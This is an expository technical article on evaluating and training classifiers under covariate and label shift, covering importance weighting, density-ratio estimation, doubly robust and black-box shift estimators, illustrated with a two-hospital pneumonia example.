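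If the covariate shift assumption is false, the formula still gives an estimate, but it can be wrong. For example, if the second hospital's inpatients have complications that the images don't show, and the classifier is wrong on 40% of them, the true target risk is 22.5%, but the weighted estimate stays near 17.5%. If overlap fails, the formula leaves out part of the target population. For example, if 10% of the second hospital's patients are children, whom the first hospital never treats, the weighted sum omits their errors, and the estimate is too low by up to 10 percentage points.

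### Getting the weights from unlabeled inputs

With two groups, the hospitals can find the weights by counting. For whole images, they need the ratio of two densities in thousands of dimensions. Estimating each density and then dividing magnifies the errors of both, as *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi, 2024) points out. Most methods therefore estimate the ratio directly.

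One way is to train a second classifier, whose task is to tell the hospitals apart. We pool $n_S$ source images with $n_T$ target images, label each image with the hospital it came from, and fit a model $g(x)$ for the probability that image $x$ came from the second hospital. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}=\frac{n_T\,p_T(x)}{n_S\,p_S(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x)=\frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}.$$

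We can calculate the odds without using any diagnoses. With 1,000 images from each hospital, the pool contains 900 source and 500 target outpatients, so $g=500/1400\approx0.36$ for an outpatient and the odds are 0.56. The pool also contains 100 source and 500 target inpatients, so $g=500/600\approx0.83$ for an inpatient and the odds are 5.

The probabilities $g(x)$ have to be accurate, and a classifier that usually guesses the right hospital can still get them wrong. Errors matter most where $g$ is close to 1. Moving $g$ from 0.83 to 0.85 raises the weight from 5 to 5.7, but moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the weight from 49 to 99. If a classifier separates the two hospitals perfectly, either the supports don't overlap or the classifier has memorized its training images, and the weights are useless in both cases.

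Direct ratio fitting skips the classifier and looks for the function $s(x)$ closest to $w(x)$ in squared error. The true $w$ is unknown, but it drops out, because $\mathbb{E}_S[s\,w]=\mathbb{E}_T[s]$:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_S[(s-w)^2]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_S[s^2]-\mathbb{E}_T[s]+\text{constant}.$$

We can estimate both expectations on the right from unlabeled images alone. For outpatients the expression is $0.45s^2-0.5s$, which is lowest at $s=0.56$. Kato and colleagues use a version of this method, called unconstrained least-squares importance fitting, because it only requires solving linear equations. A related procedure minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target distribution and the reweighted source.

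Kernel mean matching instead chooses the weights so that weighted source averages agree with target averages. Matching any finite list of averages, such as the average brightness of the images, does not generally determine the density ratio. Kimura and Hino explain that kernel mean matching handles this by matching all moments together in a function space built from a Gaussian kernel.

The errors in all of these estimates carry over to the risk estimate. For one kernel method, Kato and colleagues cite an error of order $N^{-1/(2(1+\gamma))}$, where $N$ is the smaller of the two sample sizes and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, depends on how complicated the ratio is. With $\gamma=0.5$ and 10,000 images per hospital, the error is of order 0.046, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary average.

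### What the weights cost

Even exact weights make the estimate noisier. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, derive the variance of the weighted estimate from $n$ labeled source examples:

$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat R(f)]=\frac1n\Big(\mathbb{E}_T[\,w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)^2\,]-R_T(f)^2\Big).$$

For labeled examples from the target, the formula is the same but without the $w(x)$. In the example, the bracket is $0.764-0.031=0.733$, so 1,000 source records give a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for 1,000 labeled target patients. For this classifier, the 1,000 source records give the same precision as about 197 labeled target records.

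The usual summary of this loss is the effective sample size, which depends on the weights alone:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

It equals $n$ when all weights are the same. Here the mean squared weight is $0.9\times0.56^2+0.1\times5^2=2.78$, so 1,000 labeled examples have an effective size of about $1000/2.78=360$. Maia Polo and Vicente work with the fraction $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ and prove that it converges to $e^{-D_2}$, where

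$$D_2=\ln\mathbb{E}_S[w(x)^2]$$

is the order-2 Rényi divergence of the target inputs from the source inputs. In the example $D_2=1.02$, and $e^{-1.02}=0.36$.

The figures 360 and 197 differ because the effective sample size doesn't depend on which patients the classifier gets wrong. This classifier is wrong more often on inpatients, whose weight is 5. A classifier that was wrong on 30% of outpatients and 5% of inpatients would have the same target risk and effective sample size, but the 1,000 records would be worth about 812 target records. The effective sample size is useful because the hospital can compute it before anyone looks at a diagnosis.

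Maia Polo and Vicente also prove that adding features cannot raise the limiting fraction. If five independent features each shifted from 90/10 to 50/50, the fraction would be $0.36^5\approx0.006$, and 1,000 records would have an effective size of six. The effective size would be this small even if four of the five features were unrelated to pneumonia.

The same divergence appears in the bounds that Cortes, Mansour and Mohri published in 2010. In Maia Polo and Vicente's restatement, the bound for losses in [0, 1] holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all models in the class at once:

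$$R_T(f)-\hat R(f)\;\le\;2^{5/4}\,e^{D_2/2}\left(\frac{p\,\ln(2en/p)+\ln(4/\delta)}{n}\right)^{3/8}.$$

Here $p$ is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. The bound requires a finite mean squared weight but no upper limit on individual weights. However, its exponent is $3/8$ instead of $1/2$, so halving the bracketed term's contribution takes more than six times as many examples, rather than four times as many. With $D_2=1.02$, 95% confidence and the smallest class, $p=1$, the bound is 0.78 for 1,000 examples and 0.07 for a million. For one model fixed in advance, Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, gives about 0.14 with 1,000 examples, so certifying a model on a held-out sample again takes fewer examples.

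The mean squared weight can also be infinite, even when overlap holds everywhere. In Kouw and Loog's example, the target inputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the source inputs one with standard deviation 0.75, so the limiting effective fraction is about 63%. If the source standard deviation were 0.70, the mean squared weight would be infinite and this bound would give no guarantee.

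### Cross-validation with weights

Cross-validation holds out each part of the labeled data in turn, trains on the rest and averages the held-out losses. Under covariate shift this average estimates the source risk, so it can favor the wrong settings for the target. Importance-weighted cross-validation multiplies each held-out loss by the example's importance weight. Kimura and Hino show that when it holds out one example at a time, its expectation is the target risk of a model trained on $n-1$ examples, which is close to that of a model trained on all $n$.

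With small samples, however, the estimate is usually too low, as in the scanner example, because most samples miss the rare errors that carry large weights. Kouw and Loog measured this skewness by drawing 10,000 data sets from their pair of normal distributions and evaluating one fixed linear classifier on each. With two examples per data set, about two thirds of the estimates were below average. (Their abstract gives the opposite direction, but their histograms and discussion agree on underestimates.)

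They then used the weighted risk to choose a regularization parameter whose best value was about 0.28. On average, the chosen value was about 1 too high for data sets where the weighted risk was an underestimate, and about 2 too low for the others. This difference had almost disappeared with 32 examples. They expect problems with more dimensions to need more validation data.

### Smaller weights, some bias

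If a few large weights cause the variance, making them smaller will reduce it. Shimodaira himself proposed flattening the weights to $w(x)^\lambda$, where $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary training and $\lambda=1$ gives the exact weights. Yamada and co-authors proposed relative weights in 2013,

$$\frac{p_T(x)}{(1-\lambda)\,p_S(x)+\lambda\,p_T(x)},$$

which can't exceed $1/\lambda$. Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen limit with the limit. The table applies each method to the two groups, with the weights rescaled to average 1 over the source.

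| Weights | Group A | Group B | Expected estimate | Standard error, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 7.5% | 0.8 points |
| Relative, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.88 | 2.06 | 10.1% | 1.2 points |
| Flattened, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.83 | 2.5 | 11.25% | 1.4 points |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.79 | 2.86 | 12.1% | 1.6 points |
| Exact | 0.56 | 5 | 17.5% | 2.7 points |

Each step toward the exact weights removes bias and adds variance. With 1,000 labels, the exact weights are clearly best, because the flattened estimate has a bias of more than 6 points. With fewer than about 135 labels, the flattened estimate has the lower mean squared error. But the hospital can't calculate this threshold without knowing the error rate in each group, which is what it is trying to learn.

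### Adding a prediction of the loss

Another way to reduce the noise is to predict the classifier's loss from the input. Let $\mu(x)$ be the classifier's expected loss on patients with image $x$. Under covariate shift, $\mu$ is the same at both hospitals, so one can fit an estimate $\hat\mu$ to the labeled source data and average it over the archive. A doubly robust estimate does this and then uses the weights to correct the prediction's mistakes:

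$$\hat R_{\text{DR}}(f)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\hat\mu(x'_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat w(x_i)\,[\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)-\hat\mu(x_i)\,],$$

where the $x'_j$ are the $m$ archive images. If $\hat w$ and $\hat\mu$ come from separate data, the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat w(x)-w(x))\,(\mu(x)-\hat\mu(x))\big].$$

The doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the predicted losses are correct. If both are slightly wrong, its bias comes from the product of their errors. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.67 and 4 instead of 0.56 and 5, and the fitted loss for inpatients is 25% instead of 30%. The weighted estimate and the average predicted loss both average 15%, while the doubly robust estimate averages 17%, half a percentage point below the true risk.

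It also has less variance. In the example, with the correct functions, 1,000 labels and 10,000 archive images, its standard error is 2.3 points instead of 2.7, because averaging over the archive reduces the noise from how many inpatients the labeled sample happens to contain. The noise in inpatients' diagnoses remains, and only more labeled inpatients can reduce it.

Kato and colleagues use the same construction to train regression models. They split the data in half, fit the ratio and an outcome prediction on one half, compute the risk on the other, and then swap the halves. This cross-fitting prevents the fitted functions from adapting to noise in the examples used to compute the risk. Their estimator of the model's parameters converges to the right values if either function does. However, the minimized objective can misestimate the target risk. Its correction uses the squared gap between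 the predicted outcome and the model's output, which leaves out the random variation in outcomes. If the ratio is wrong, the objective is off by the same amount for every model, so it still selects the same model but gives the wrong risk.

Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2023), in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift*, study the case where some target labels are available and the source data are used to make the estimate more precise. For one kind of shift other than covariate shift, their estimator remains accurate even if its fitted function is wrong. They prove that this full protection is impossible under covariate shift, at least under common parametrizations of the problem.

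### When the source labels are themselves a selection

So far every source patient has had a diagnosis on record. In practice, a hospital confirms pneumonia only in patients whom a doctor decided to test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to estimate the target risk of a fixed model in this case. Let $D=1$ if the patient's label is on record and let $\pi_S(x)$ be the probability of this among source patients with input $x$. Then

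$$R_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_S\left[w(x)\,\frac{D}{\pi_S(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right].$$

The formula requires four assumptions. Among source patients with the same recorded inputs, whether a patient gets a label must not depend on the label. Covariate shift must hold. Every source patient's probability of being labeled, given their recorded inputs, must exceed some fixed positive number, and the ratio $w(x)$ must have an upper limit.

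Suppose the first hospital tests 80% of outpatients and 40% of inpatients. A thousand patients then yield 720 labeled outpatients and 40 labeled inpatients. If we apply only the weights 0.56 and 5 and rescale them, the estimate is 13.3%, because inpatients still make up too little of the weighted sample. Dividing by the testing rates changes the weights to 0.69 and 12.5 and restores the estimate to 17.5%. The effective sample size falls to about 152.

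The two factors combine, up to a constant, into one ratio between target patients and labeled source patients. A domain classifier trained on only those two sets would therefore estimate the whole correction in one step. The correction would not help if doctors ordered tests because of something they saw at the bedside but did not record. The labeled patients would then be sicker than they appear from their records, and Ulichney and Coston note that we cannot test for this directly with the observed data.

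The paper turns the formula into a doubly robust estimator and tests it on synthetic data and on eICU, a database of intensive-care records. The estimator tracked the true target risk more closely than either simple combinations of standard corrections or methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

### Ratios with no upper limit

Ulichney and Coston assume bounded weights, as does much of the theory. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and does not require the ratio to be known. In its simplest example, the source inputs are uniform on $[0, 1]$ and the target density is $-\ln x$. The weight grows without limit near zero, but the mean squared weight is 2, so the effective sample size is half the actual sample size.

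Their method first estimates the relative ratio with a mixing share $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and is therefore easier to fit. It then cuts the estimate off just below $1/\alpha$ and converts it back:

$$w(x)=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\phi(x)}{1-\alpha\,\phi(x)},$$

where $\phi$ is the relative ratio. The cutoff is necessary because the conversion is unstable near the limit. With $\alpha=0.5$, a relative ratio of 1.96 corresponds to a weight of 49 and one of 1.98 to a weight of 99.

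The guarantee assumes that the relative ratio is smooth, with smoothness measured by a number $\iota\ge\tfrac12$, and that $w^m$ has a finite average over the source for some $m>2$. The exponent in the error bound for $w$ is $\frac{\iota}{2\iota+1}\left(1-\frac4m\right)$, so the bound shrinks with more data only if $m>4$.

Liu and colleagues also work out how many unlabeled inputs are enough for the final regression to learn almost as fast as if the weights were known. When all moments are finite, about $n^{1+1/(2\iota)}$ unlabeled inputs from each hospital are enough for $n$ labeled ones. For 1,000 labels and ignoring constants, that is about a million at $\iota=\tfrac12$ and 32,000 at $\iota=1$. The results are purely theoretical. They assume that the kernel class contains the true regression function, in which case unweighted training also converges to that function. Liu and colleagues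 leave open the case where the class does not contain it.

### Weighting in a learned representation

Another remedy is to compute the ratio from fewer features. If four of the five features in the earlier example are irrelevant to pneumonia, the hospital could use the fifth alone, and the effective sample size would rise from 6 to 360. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* uses a representation $U$ of the input that a neural network learns from labeled source data. The method trains a domain classifier on $U$ and fits the weighted predictor on a separate labeled sample.

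The weight for a given $U$ is the average of $w(x)$ over source inputs that share that $U$. Averaging removes some variance, and for a fixed predictor on $U$ with exact weights the reduction in the variance of one weighted loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\,\ell^2\,\operatorname{Var}_S(w(x)\mid U)\,\big].$$

This requires that $U$ keep everything in the input that helps predict the label. In the two-group example, if the representation did not distinguish inpatients from outpatients, all weights would be 1 and the estimate would return to 7.5%.

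The paper exactly solves a model in which the task is to fit a constant prediction and each irrelevant feature has a shift of size $\tau$ between $-1$ and 1. If the weights use all features, each irrelevant feature multiplies the leading term of the excess risk by $1+\tau^2/3$, so ten such features with $\tau=0.9$ multiply it by about 11. Weights computed from the learned feature avoid this factor.

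The experiments compare four versions of the method on six data sets, with accuracies averaged over ten runs. Weighting in the learned representation gave higher accuracy than the same representation without weights on every data set, by 1.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Weights computed from the original inputs helped much less. Compared with using no weights, they raised accuracy on three data sets, made no difference on two, and lowered it from 84.8% to 81.6% on the sixth. However, the experiments used flattened weights, which the paper's convergence theorems don't cover.

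The advantage largely disappeared when the networks started from features pretrained on a large image collection. On three of the four targets in Office-Caltech, a set of object photographs from four sources, the weighted method scored 85.9%, 76.9% and 83.4%, while ordinary training with no adaptation scored 95.8%, 87.5% and 100%. On the fourth target, the weighted method scored 100% and ordinary training scored 91.5%. These results are a reason to doubt that weighting improves a network that already has good features. However, they compare whole training pipelines, so they don't isolate the effect of the weights, and nobody has established that the photographs satisfy covariate shift.

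### Whether training needs the weights

That doubt has a theoretical basis. Suppose 10% of outpatients and 50% of inpatients have pneumonia at both hospitals. A model that can use the patient's group will learn these two rates from the source data with or without weights, because giving everyone in a group the same weight does not change the group's average. Weights do change what a model learns if it must predict a single rate for all patients. Unweighted training then gives 14%, the source average, while the best single rate for the target is 30%.

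Statisticians call a model class well specified if it contains the true relation between input and label. Shimodaira found that weighting helps parametric models, which have a fixed number of parameters, when they are misspecified and is unnecessary when they are well specified. Later work seemed to show that weighting is unnecessary for flexible methods too. Kpotufe and Martinet, for example, proved in 2021 that an unweighted nearest-neighbor classifier can learn at the best possible rate under covariate shift. Gogolashvili and colleagues point out that most of these results assume a well-specified model. For kernel regression, they prove that a misspecified model converges to the best approximation of the truth under the input distribution implied by the weights, which is the source distribution if there are no weights. A flexible class can still be misspecified, for instance if its functions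 are all smooth and the true one has a jump.

The evidence on neural networks comes mainly from Byrd and Lipton, who in 2019 trained deep classifiers with different weights on the two classes. According to Gogolashvili and colleagues, the weights affected these networks early in training, but the effect faded once a network had separated the positive examples from the negative ones. This is expected when a network can fit every training example, because its loss on each example approaches zero, and a network with zero loss on every example minimizes both the weighted and the unweighted objective.

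Xu and co-authors gave a theoretical account of this fading in 2021, but they also proved a generalization bound that suggests weighted training benefits neural networks. Gogolashvili and colleagues interpret the robustness of very large models as a sign that they are nearly well specified, which would reconcile the findings.

Reweighting doesn't add labeled data. If the first hospital has only 100 labeled inpatients, a network may fit all of them and still be wrong on 30% of new inpatients, whatever weight the 100 were given in training.

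### Evaluating a fixed model

These objections don't apply to evaluation, where the model is fixed and the weights only have to give each group's errors the right share of the average. A network that fits its training data perfectly has a weighted training loss of zero, but it still makes mistakes on held-out patients. In the example, the held-out average is 7.5% unweighted and 17.5% weighted, even if weighting had no effect on training. A well-specified model does not remove this gap either.

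The gap matters whenever the hospital chooses between models. Suppose a second classifier is wrong on 9% of patients in both groups. It looks worse than the first on unweighted held-out data, where the first has an error of 7.5%. But it would be much better at the second hospital, where the first classifier's error is 17.5%. Qiu and colleagues suggest estimating the difference between two models' losses directly. With 1,000 held-out source patients and exact weights, the expected difference is 8.5 percentage points. If the two classifiers' mistakes are independent within each group, the standard error is about 3 points, so the weighted comparison will usually pick the second classifier.

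## When only class frequencies change: once, or continuously

Covariate shift requires a weight for every possible image, but under label shift the hospitals need only one per class, because images within a class have the same distribution at both hospitals. The second hospital has no diagnoses, so it can't count its pneumonia cases. Lipton and colleagues proposed inferring the class priors, meaning the share of each class among target patients, from an existing classifier's predictions on the unlabeled images. They call the method black-box shift estimation because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

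### From predicted labels to class priors

Let $\hat y=f(x)$ be the label that the classifier predicts. The prediction depends only on the image, so if pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, the classifier flags the same fraction of pneumonia patients at both. The same is true of healthy patients. In symbols, $p_T(\hat y=i\mid y=j)=p_S(\hat y=i\mid y=j)$. Summing over the true classes gives

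$$p_T(\hat y=i)=\sum_j p_S(\hat y=i\mid y=j)\,\pi_j,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q=A\pi,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the share of class $j$ in the target, $q$ lists the frequencies of the predicted labels there, and $A$ is the source confusion matrix, whose column $j$ shows how the classifier labels patients of class $j$. The first hospital estimates $A$ from held-out labeled patients, and the second estimates $q$ by running the classifier on its archive. The class priors are then $\pi=A^{-1}q$.

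The target risk of any model $g$ follows from the priors and the per-class source risks:

$$R_T(g)=\sum_j\pi_j\,R_j(g),\qquad R_j(g)=\mathbb{E}_S[\,\ell(g(x),y)\mid y=j\,].$$

Here $g$ need not be the classifier $f$ that supplied the predictions. The formula is equivalent to giving each source patient of class $j$ the weight $w_j=\pi_j/p_S(y=j)$, and the hospital can use the same weights in training.

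Suppose 10% of the first hospital's patients have pneumonia, and the classifier flags 80% of those with the disease and 5% of those without it. Its source error is $0.1\times20\%+0.9\times5\%=6.5\%$. At the second hospital it flags 20% of the images. The prior must satisfy $0.80\pi+0.05(1-\pi)=0.20$, so

$$\pi=\frac{0.20-0.05}{0.80-0.05}=0.20.$$

The target error is then $0.2\times20\%+0.8\times5\%=8\%$. The flagged share equals the prior here only because missed cases and false alarms are each 4% of patients and cancel out. If half the patients had pneumonia, the classifier would flag 42.5%.

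The method can also estimate the true January rate of pneumonia in the earlier August classifier example. If the classifier detects 60% of cases and has a false-positive rate of 0.04%, it flags about 0.1% of patients in August, as expected. The estimated January rate is then $(0.05-0.0004)/(0.6-0.0004)\approx8.3\%$, above the 5% of patients that the classifier flags, as Lipton and colleagues suspected.

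Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that epidemiologists had been correcting screening test results in a similar way since the 1960s. Their paper adds error bounds and applies the idea to high-dimensional inputs, such as images. The calculation does not depend on the number of dimensions, because the classifier has already reduced each image to one label.

### Three assumptions

The derivation requires label shift, a source that contains every class in the target, and an invertible confusion matrix. With two classes, the matrix is invertible exactly when the true-positive rate differs from the false-positive rate. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate. One that flags 20% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones is usually wrong, but it is as useful here as the same classifier with its answers reversed.

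The hospitals can check the confusion matrix using only source labels. If it is close to singular, Lipton and colleagues suggest replacing the predicted labels with predicted probabilities, or merging classes that the classifier cannot tell apart. After merging, the hospitals can estimate only the combined share of those classes, but they can still estimate the share of each other class.

If the confusion matrix is known, the estimated priors are unbiased, because the observed frequencies are unbiased and $A^{-1}$ combines them linearly. When the hospital also has to estimate the matrix, inverting it introduces some bias, but Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate still converges to the true priors as both samples grow.

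### What the error depends on

Their error bound is

$$\|\hat w-w\|^2\le\frac{c}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\ln n}{n}+\frac{k\ln m}{m}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of labeled source examples used for the confusion matrix, $m$ the number of unlabeled target inputs, $k$ the number of classes and $c$ a constant. The term with $n$ comes from errors in the confusion matrix, and the term with $m$ from errors in the predicted-label frequencies. More unlabeled images therefore shrink only the second term. The factor $\|w\|^2$ grows when a class is much more common in the target than in the source.

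The most important quantity is $\sigma_{\min}$, the smallest singular value of the joint confusion matrix $C$, whose entries are $p_S(\hat y=i,y=j)$. This matrix satisfies $q=Cw$. The smallest singular value is the least factor by which a matrix stretches any vector, so inverting the matrix can magnify an error by up to $1/\sigma_{\min}$. In the example,

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.08&0.045\\0.02&0.855\end{pmatrix},\qquad\sigma_{\min}\approx0.079,$$

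and inversion can magnify an error in the frequencies almost 13 times. For a perfect classifier, $\sigma_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest source class, here 0.1. For a classifier that cannot distinguish two classes at all it is zero, and the bound becomes infinite.

A rare class therefore causes trouble even with a good classifier. With the same detection rates but equal numbers of sick and healthy source patients, $\sigma_{\min}$ would be 0.37. Lipton and colleagues recommend giving the classes equal shares of the source data if one can choose whom to label and knows nothing about the target. Among several classifiers, they suggest using the one with the largest $\sigma_{\min}$, which can be estimated from labeled source data alone.

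The bound describes how the error scales but is too loose to use as a confidence interval. It applies only if $n>80\ln n/\sigma_{\min}^2$, which is about 154,000 labeled patients in the example and about 5,100 with balanced classes. The actual error is far smaller than these sample sizes suggest. With 10,000 labeled patients and 10,000 archive images, the standard error of the inferred 20% is about 0.7 percentage points. For a poor classifier that flags 30% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, the standard error would be about 6 points, because the inversion divides by 0.10 instead of 0.75.

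Lipton and colleagues tested black-box shift estimation on handwritten digits and small photographs, resampling the classes to create the shift. They compared it with a form of kernel mean matching adapted to label shift. The kernel method could not handle more than about 8,000 examples, and its error fell more slowly as the data grew. On very small data sets, the kernel method did better, because black-box shift estimation used half the labeled data to train the classifier.

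### When the classes themselves change

Now suppose that the second hospital has a different scanner, which raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 10%. Only 2% of its patients have pneumonia. The classifier flags $0.02\times80\%+0.98\times10\%=11.4\%$ of images. The hospital still uses the source confusion matrix and infers a prior of

$$\frac{0.114-0.05}{0.75}\approx8.5\%,$$

more than four times the true figure. It estimates the error at $0.085\times20\%+0.915\times5\%\approx6.3\%$, while the true error is $0.02\times20\%+0.98\times10\%=10.2\%$. A larger archive would only measure the 11.4% more exactly.

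Nothing in the predicted labels would alert the hospital, because any flagged share between 5% and 80% fits some prior perfectly.

Knowing the true prior would not have helped either. With a prior of 2% and the old detection rates, the estimated error is 5.3%, even further from 10.2%. This is because the per-class risks also come from the source, and one of them is wrong for the new scanner.

As in the one-bit example, the mistake also makes the hospital choose the wrong model. A rule that never predicts pneumonia has an error of 2% here, but the hospital estimates that error at 8.5% and keeps the classifier.

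### Regularized weights

Even when label shift holds, a small labeled sample can produce an estimated confusion matrix that is nearly singular, and its inverse can then be arbitrarily wrong. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues avoid inverting the matrix. They write $s=w-\mathbf{1}$ for the amount of shift, which is zero if the class frequencies have not changed, and choose

$$\hat s=\arg\min_s\;\|\hat C s-\hat b\|+\Delta\,\|s\|.$$

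$\hat b$ is the change in predicted-label frequencies between the hospitals. In the example, the flagged share rises from 12.5% to 20%, so the entries of $\hat b$ are 0.075 and $-0.075$. The constant $\Delta$ is an upper bound on the error in $\hat C$, so the penalty pulls the estimate more strongly toward no shift when the confusion matrix is less certain.

Their error bound still contains $1/\sigma_{\min}$ but requires no minimum sample size. The bound depends on the shift through $\|s\|$ instead of $\|w\|$, so that term disappears when there is no shift.

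The hospital can then apply only part of the estimated shift by setting $\hat w=\mathbf{1}+\lambda\hat s$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The bound on excess risk becomes

$$\text{sampling error}+(1-\lambda)\|s\|+\lambda\,\epsilon_s,$$

where $\epsilon_s$ bounds the error of $\hat s$. Ignoring part of a real shift costs $(1-\lambda)\|s\|$, and trusting a noisy estimate costs $\lambda\epsilon_s$. If the hospital had estimated the shift exactly but set $\lambda=0.5$, it would act as if 15% of patients had pneumonia, and it would put the classifier's error at 7.25% instead of 8%.

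Because the bound is linear in $\lambda$, it favors one of the two extremes. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues give a rule, ignoring logarithmic factors, that applies the full correction when the number of unlabeled inputs is at least

$$\frac{1}{s_{\max}^2\,(\sigma_{\min}-1/\sqrt n)^2},$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the largest shift the user wants to guard against. With 10,000 labeled source patients and $\sigma_{\min}=0.079$, a shift of size 1, roughly the size in the example, needs about 210 archive images. A shift of size 0.1 needs about 21,000. A small shift is harder to measure, and ignoring it does less harm.

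In experiments on the same kinds of images, the reported weight errors were about ten times smaller than those of earlier methods when the shift was large and unlabeled data were plentiful. With few unlabeled examples, partially applying the weights raised accuracy by at least 10% over both full weighting and no weighting.

### Maximum likelihood

Predicted labels discard information. A patient to whom the classifier gives a 51% chance of pneumonia counts the same as one with a 99% chance. A different method, which Saerens and co-authors introduced in 2002, uses the probabilities themselves. Under label shift, the target density is $p_S(x)\sum_j w_j\,p_S(y=j\mid x)$, so the likelihood of the archive depends on the weights only through the sum. Replacing the true probabilities with the classifier's outputs $f_j(x)$ gives

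$$\hat w=\arg\max_w\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ln\sum_j w_j\,f_j(x'_i),$$

where the $x'_i$ are the archive images, the weights cannot be negative, and the class priors they imply must sum to one.

A simple way to find the maximum is to repeat two steps: adjust each patient's probability to the current prior, then use the average of the adjusted probabilities as the new prior. Suppose the outputs take only the two values that the source confusion matrix implies, 64% for flagged patients and 2.3% for the others. Starting at the source prior of 10%, the procedure gives 14.6%, 17.4% and 18.8%, and converges to 20%, the same answer as matrix inversion.

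The two methods agree here because the outputs are calibrated, meaning that 64% of the source patients with an output of 64% have pneumonia. Suppose instead that an overconfident network outputs 95% for flagged patients and 0.1% for the others. If half the target patients have pneumonia, it flags 42.5% of them. Maximum likelihood counts nearly all flagged patients and almost no others as having pneumonia, so it estimates a prior of about 42.5%, while inversion correctly gives 50%.

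Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that maximum likelihood converges to the true weights if the outputs are calibrated on the source and the confusion matrix built from the predicted probabilities is invertible. With more than two classes, the whole vector of probabilities must be calibrated, and calibrating each class separately is not enough. Their bound on the error of the estimated weights has two terms. The first shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of unlabeled inputs. The second is proportional to the calibration error, which only labeled source data can reduce.

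Maximum likelihood needs stronger assumptions about the classifier than matrix inversion does, but it is more accurate when they hold. In experiments on synthetic data, digits and small photographs, Garg and colleagues found that its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, with larger gains under larger shifts. They recalibrated the networks on held-out source data and created the label shift by resampling.

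They then repeated maximum likelihood with the coarse probabilities from the confusion matrix, as in the example above, and it did about as well as inversion. So the advantage comes from the finer probabilities, not from maximizing a likelihood. This explains an earlier finding by Alexandari and co-authors that maximum likelihood does worse than inversion with an ordinary neural network but better after the network is recalibrated.

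### Contaminated target data

An archive may contain images that belong to none of the source classes, such as scans of the wrong body part. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, bounds the damage they can do to the maximum-likelihood estimate. Suppose that a fraction $\lambda_0$ of the archive comes from an arbitrary other distribution, and that the classifier's probabilities are otherwise exact. For any $\xi>0$, with probability at least $1-e^{-\xi}$,

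$$c\,\|\hat\pi-\pi\|_1^2\;\le\;\lambda_0+\frac{k\ln(m/k)+\xi}{m},$$

where $\pi$ contains the class shares among the uncontaminated images and $c$ depends on how well separated the classes are. The bound depends on the amount of contamination but not on what the contaminating images look like. A similar bound covers a fixed set of outliers, with their share of the archive in place of $\lambda_0$.

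With two classes and 10,000 images, the term $k\ln(m/k)/m$ is about 0.0017, so around 17 stray images would not noticeably weaken the guarantee. With more contamination, the error bound grows as $\sqrt{\lambda_0}$. In the running example, if 1% of the archive consists of stray images and the classifier flags all of them, the flagged share rises from 20% to 20.8%, and the prior inferred by matrix inversion rises to 21.1%.

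The scanner example is also a case of contamination, since we can treat about 5.2% of the archive as images that the classifier always flags and the rest as following the source classes. Lecestre's theorem bounds the error that these images cause in the prior. It does not cover the change in the classifier's false-positive rate, which caused most of the error in the hospital's risk estimate.

### Updating a deployed model without labels

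Class frequencies rarely change just once. Pneumonia becomes more common in winter and less common in spring, and the second hospital might want to update its model every week from that week's images. Wu and co-authors studied this problem in 2021, and *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gave an estimator with a firmer theoretical basis.

In round $t$, the hospital receives a batch $S_t$ of unlabeled images. The class priors $\pi_t$ may differ in every round, but the images within each class keep the source distribution. If $R_j(\theta)$ is the source risk on class $j$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, the current risk is $R_t(\theta)=\sum_j\pi_{t,j}R_j(\theta)$. The estimate applies black-box shift estimation to the current batch:

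$$\hat R_t(\theta)=\sum_j\big[\hat A^{-1}\hat q_t\big]_j\,\hat R_j(\theta),$$

where $\hat q_t$ contains the frequencies of the labels that the original classifier predicts on the batch. The hospital keeps its labeled source data to compute $\hat R_j$ and its gradient as the parameters change.

The lemma of Bai and colleagues states that the average of $\hat R_t(\theta)$ over possible batches is exactly $R_t(\theta)$ under three conditions, in addition to label shift:

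- The parameters $\theta$ do not depend on the current batch $S_t$.
- The confusion matrix is invertible and known exactly, so $\hat A=A$.
- The per-class source risks are also known exactly, so $\hat R_j(\theta)=R_j(\theta)$ for every class.

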